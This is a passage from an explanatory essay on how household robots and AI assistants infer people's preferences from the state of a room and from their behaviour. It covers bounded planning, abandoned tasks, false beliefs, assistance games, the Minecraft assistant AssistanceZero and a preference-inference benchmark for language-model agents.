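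| | Possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann-rational | Time, limited planner | Time, Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi delivering a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 s | 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

Much of the difference in accuracy arises because the standard method has to compute a full policy for every possible goal, and these calculations usually failed to converge in the larger tasks. With advance information about which states the person would visit, the standard method scored between 80% and 100% and outperformed the limited planner on all four tasks. After only a quarter of the actions, though, the limited planner was more accurate than this assisted version on three of them.

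A comparison with people gives better evidence that the psychology is right. Eight volunteers watched ten recorded paths through the maze, six of which contained detours or ended in failure, and judged which gem the figure wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner and 0.51 with the assisted standard method, a large gap, though from a small sample. In one recording the figure turns back to fetch a second key. The volunteers took this as a sign that it wanted the gem behind the second door. The standard method treats an undone step as ordinary noise, so its estimate hardly changed.

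All the goals in these tests are final preferences, as in the puzzles of Chandra and colleagues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest representing goals as hierarchies. For example, Alice looks for tape in order to pack, packs in order to move, and moves because she has a new job across town. A robot that knew only about the move would keep loading the van after the job fell through. If it knew the whole hierarchy, it could infer that Alice no longer had a reason to pack.

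### Half-painted walls

The model must also allow for people abandoning tasks. A robot that finds a half-painted wall might think that Alice likes it that way, that she is still painting it, or that she has given up. Even if she rarely gives up, the last explanation can be the most likely, because abandoned jobs stay unfinished for longer. Suppose a paint job normally leaves the wall half painted for one week, but one job in ten is abandoned and leaves it that way for a year. Ten jobs then produce nine weeks of work in progress and 52 weeks of abandoned work, so a robot that arrives at a random time and finds a half-painted wall has an 85% chance of looking at an abandoned job, and dusty paint tins would make that almost certain.

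Alice may still want a finished wall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that machines should not treat people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it, and they cite experiments in which 18-month-old children helped adults after seeing them try something and fail. To represent an abandoned goal that Alice still holds, the state has to include her current plan, and the model has to allow some chance at each step that she drops the plan for a reason other than a change in what she wants, such as running out of time. The robot can then consider both finishing the wall and leaving it. Since the two call for different colours of paint, it should ask Alice.

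### What Alice believes

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes this person knew the opening hours has to infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks. Similarly, a removal firm may have cancelled Alice's van and sent her a message she hasn't read. If the robot has seen the message and assumes Alice has too, it concludes that she packed even though she knew the boxes wouldn't leave. It then gives the boxes a weight of about 0.35, close to the finite-horizon answer, even though its model includes her whole future.

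RLSP uses the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) both to calculate Q, where they describe what Alice expects to happen, and to sum over possible pasts, where they describe what did happen. Allowing Alice to have mistaken beliefs means using different dynamics in the two calculations. The algorithm barely changes, but the robot has to infer what Alice believes as well as what she wants, and either a false belief or an unusual preference can often explain the same room.

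The model must also represent what Alice is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans note that if a model assumes people can do something they can't, it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it. If a heavy wardrobe stands in front of Alice's window, a model that assumes she can move it alone might infer that she likes the dark, when in fact she can't move it.

### Preferences that change

RLSP's weights stay constant throughout the lookback window, so a treadmill Alice bought three years ago counts as much as one she bought yesterday. A model could instead give each preference a small chance of changing every month. At 2% a month, the chance that her enthusiasm for running has lasted three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%.

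Some of these changes happen because people are finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning which of several options is best. In simulations of 100,000 runs, robots with the correct model of how the person learns improved the results for all four imperfect learners tested. Robots that assumed the person already knew the best option and made only random errors sometimes left the person worse off than if they had received no help.

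Addiction is harder to handle because a person's behaviour can stay constant while it is unclear whether that behaviour reflects their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because of denial or an expectation of relapse. They argue that standard methods would not recover this person's values even from unlimited experiments on how the person acts in different circumstances. They mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after long reflection or a trial period, but a household robot will find few records of such reflection, even where there is plenty of evidence of smoking.

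### More than one resident

If Alice likes a room at 18 degrees and her partner likes it at 22, they may settle on 20. RLSP would infer that a single person wants 20 degrees, although neither of them does. Treating two people as one is also a problem when there are packing boxes but only one of them is moving out, because the robot should help that person pack and leave the other's books on the shelf.

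People can sometimes tell from traces how many others were present. In another experiment, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 40 adults 15 maps of rooms, each with two piles of cookie crumbs, and asked whether one or two people had been there. Their model evaluates explanations of the crumbs that use one path and then two. Its answers had a correlation of 0.76 with the participants', compared with 0.19 for a statistical model based on simple distances. The model agreed with people less closely than it had for a single visitor, and least closely where the evidence favoured one answer but was not conclusive.

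They also asked 40 people to draw the path they thought a single visitor had taken. The drawings matched the model's reconstructions far better than they matched random movement, though people drew inefficient routes more often than the model did. The goals and doors in the drawings correlated at 0.89 with the judgements other participants had given directly, which supports the idea that people reconstruct events when they make these judgements. But participants were told that every visitor went straight to one of three goals, and the model assumed full knowledge of the room, so the experiments leave out most of the complications of a real household.

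Information from outside the observed state can help to assign responsibility. *Who went fishing?* gives the example of a shared kitchen, where people can infer from the state of the room what happened and who did it. Its experiment looks at another source of evidence, how much blame each member of a group received after the group failed to coordinate well. A robot that hears Alice's flatmate apologise for the pans gains evidence about who was responsible that it could not get from the pans alone.

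### Alice knows that the robot is coming

So far the robot has arrived unannounced, but most people would know that they had ordered one. Alice may leave the dishes in the sink because the robot can wash them tomorrow, which makes its arrival part of her plan.

Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 0.5 units per step to Alice and the effort of washing up subtracts 1 unit. If the dishes would otherwise stay dirty for ten steps, washing them is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and she washes them with 98% probability. If a robot will wash them after one step, washing them herself is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the probability falls to 38%. If she doesn't care about a clean kitchen, she leaves the dishes with 73% probability in either case. A robot that ignores its own arrival therefore calculates that dirty dishes are about 40 times as likely if Alice doesn't care as if she does. Once it accounts for its arrival,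 the ratio is only 1.2, so the dishes are hardly evidence of her preferences.

The robot's arrival also gives Alice new options. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 boring days, a system that infers that the person likes the task predicts that they will keep doing it even when a shortcut to the goal appears. A household robot is often such a shortcut. If it infers that Alice enjoys packing, it may leave her to pack by herself.

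### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical description of a person and a machine that act in the same environment and share a reward function which only the person knows. The idea goes back to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set it out as follows. The game starts by drawing a state and the reward weights θ from a known distribution. At each step Alice and the robot both act, and they receive the same reward, which may depend on both actions. Alice chooses with knowledge of θ. The robot can use only the history of states and actions. Both try to maximise

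E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ(Alice), aₜ(robot); θ) ]

where E is the average over everything that is uncertain, including θ.

The robot's score in this game depends on θ, not on Alice's approval, so it gains nothing by pleasing her with something she doesn't really want. It has a reason to ask questions and watch what she does, because a better estimate of θ leads to better actions later. It also has to consider several possible values of θ, whereas the examples so far have mostly used only the single most probable set of weights.

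In 2020, Shah and others showed that if Alice's policy is fixed, the robot's side of the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. In this kind of decision problem, the robot can't see part of the state, here θ, and has to act on a belief about it. The reduction requires a model of how Alice responds to the robot, so her decision to leave the dishes has to be in that model from the start.

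Shah's dissertation places learning from the observed state inside this kind of model. The robot forms its prior belief about the reward from the state of the room, then updates that belief using Alice's later behaviour. A robot designed to maximise an unknown reward will use any evidence about it, so learning from the room doesn't need a special rule.

Asking the human questions reduces the damage a finite horizon can do. After seeing one room full of boxes, the finite-horizon robot believed with 67% probability that Alice likes them. Suppose it asks whether she would want them there if she weren't moving, and she answers correctly 95% of the time. If she says no, the robot's confidence that she likes boxes falls to about 10%. But if it keeps interpreting Alice as someone who stops planning at the present moment, each new action misleads it again. For example, when she tapes up another box,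 it becomes more confident that she likes boxes.

### Acting, asking and waiting

The boxes also show when each of these is the best choice. Return to the robot that thinks Alice is moving with a probability of 97.5% and loves boxes with a probability of 2.5%. It is evening, and the robot could carry the boxes out to the driveway. If Alice is moving, this saves her 2 units of work. If she loves boxes, it costs her 20 units when she can put them back as they were and 100 when she can't restore her arrangement. The robot could also wait until she starts loading in the morning, which is safe but saves her only 1 unit. A question costs her 0.3 units if she is awake and 1.5 if the robot has to wake her. Assuming that she answers correctly, the expected benefits are:

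| | She can restore the boxes | She can't restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Carry them out now | 1.45 | −0.55 |
| Ask while she is awake | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Wake her and ask | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wait until morning | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If Alice is awake, the robot should ask. If she is asleep, it should carry the boxes out when a mistake would be easy to repair and wait when it wouldn't be. Asking is better than acting whenever the loss from asking is smaller than the harm the question is expected to prevent, which is 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 units if the mistake is easy to repair and 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 units if it isn't. Occasional wrong answers make little difference. If Alice answers correctly only 95% of the time, and the robot leaves the boxes alone whenever she denies that she is moving, asking while she is awake is still worth 1.53 units in the first case and 1.43 in the second.

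Some questions take a person more effort to answer than others. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) includes the effort a person needs to evaluate a proposal and lets the assistant consider it when choosing what to propose. Alice can answer "Shall I put these boxes by the front door?" in a second, but checking a complete loading plan for the van might take her longer than loading the van herself.

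A robot can also help a person without identifying their goal. Tiomkin, Kıcıman and colleagues (2020) train assistants to increase a person's ability to control their environment, for cases where there are too many possible goals to infer the right one. In Alice's house, such a robot might clear the hallway, which is useful whether the boxes are leaving or staying. It would have no reason to lock the front door, because that would take an option away from her. The approach gives little guidance when the robot must choose between her options, such as when the van outside has room for only half the furniture.

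### An assistant in *Minecraft*

For a long time, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players build things from blocks. The assistant doesn't know what house the person wants to build. Ten types of block and a grid of 1,100 positions allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions. A correct change to a block earns one point, and an incorrect change loses one.

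A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. Even after careful tuning, its assistant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person trained on human play, this assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated person made 158 changes to blocks, down from 200 when working alone, and the pair completed 80% of the house, up from 71%. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

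This assistant doesn't mistake a half-built house for what the person wants, because it has trained on finished houses and has learned that people keep building. A household robot would need similar knowledge about moves, meals and repairs. The game also makes it easy to distinguish means from ends, because players can fly and don't need scaffolding, so nearly every block that a competent player places is part of the goal. A version in which people had to build scaffolding and then take it down would be a much closer test of the boxes problem.

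*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. The measure of performance is how far the pair falls short of the best joint behaviour in hindsight. The assistant sees only the person's actions, not the hidden facts behind them, much as a robot sees Alice pack without having read the lease.

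### What current agents infer from behaviour

Language models already have much of the missing knowledge. Their training text covers moving house, so they can guess why a living room is full of boxes even if the designer hasn't included a moving van in the state. This doesn't guarantee that they infer an individual's preferences well. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this in simulated homes and other buildings. The paper's current version includes models from 2026 that newer ones have since replaced.

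In each of the 5,000 test cases, an agent sees three recordings of someone's behaviour and then receives a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple". The agent has to work out which of 290 preferences applies. Some preferences concern details, such as how full to pour a glass, while others concern where things go or the order in which to do things. The main experiments leave out the preferences about details. The score is the number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the agent's plan into the correct one, so lower is better.

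| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling and placement, planning directly | 6.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Handling and placement, stating the preference first | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Handling and placement, told the preference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Order of tasks, planning directly | 21.9 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Order of tasks, stating the preference first | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
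| Order of tasks, told the preference | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.2 |

Gemini worked from video, while the other two models received written records of the scenes and actions. All three planned almost perfectly when they knew how a person wanted things handled or placed, so nearly all of their errors on those tasks came from inferring the preference. Having the model state the preference before planning removed at least half of the error. When the preference was about the order of tasks, planning remained difficult even for a model that knew the preference.

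The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell means from ends. Its correct answers are rules such as "wash fruit before eating", and an agent gets full marks for following the rule, whatever reason it infers. An agent that thinks Alice likes washing apples would make the same plan as one that thinks she wants to avoid pesticides, but their plans would differ if the apples came in a bag marked as already washed. The work on household robots that learn from arrangements and earlier scenes has the same gap. As of late 2026, no published test of language-model agents appears to score whether they can tell a preparatory step from something a person wants for its own sake.

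### The cost of a more realistic Alice

Every addition to the model makes the calculation larger. A countdown of up to 60 days multiplies the number of states by 62, because it can take any value from 0 to 60 or indicate that nothing is planned. Three independent countdowns, for a move, a birthday and a dentist's appointment, multiply it by about 238,000. Two residents with five possible actions each have 25 combinations of actions at each step, which gives about 95 trillion possible histories over ten steps, compared with about ten million for one resident. Modeling people as limited planners avoids some of this work because the calculation only includes the states a person is likely to consider.

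More data won't always determine the extra parts of the model. Steinhardt and Evans distinguish records that follow the same people over time from snapshots of different people. If robots looked once into each of 100,000 homes and found boxes in 385 of them, the data would fit equally well whether everyone had boxes for two weeks in ten years or 385 households kept boxes permanently. Companies tend to have many more snapshots than long records.

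A flexible model can also explain too much. If the robot can assume appointments it can't see, false beliefs and forgotten plans, it can interpret any row of shoes as preparation for something, and may never conclude that Alice likes them in a row. It needs realistic estimates of how common moves, mistakes and abandoned projects are, because errors in those estimates will lead to errors in the preferences it infers.

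A more accurate account of how people plan does not always predict their behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans point out that linguists describe sentences as trees, but the most successful language models at the time of writing treated text as a sequence of words, and models with built-in tree structures had done worse. They suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, so that a wrong model isn't chosen for its average accuracy over ordinary days. In the moving example, that would mean judging a model mainly by whether it predicts what Alice does when the van arrives.
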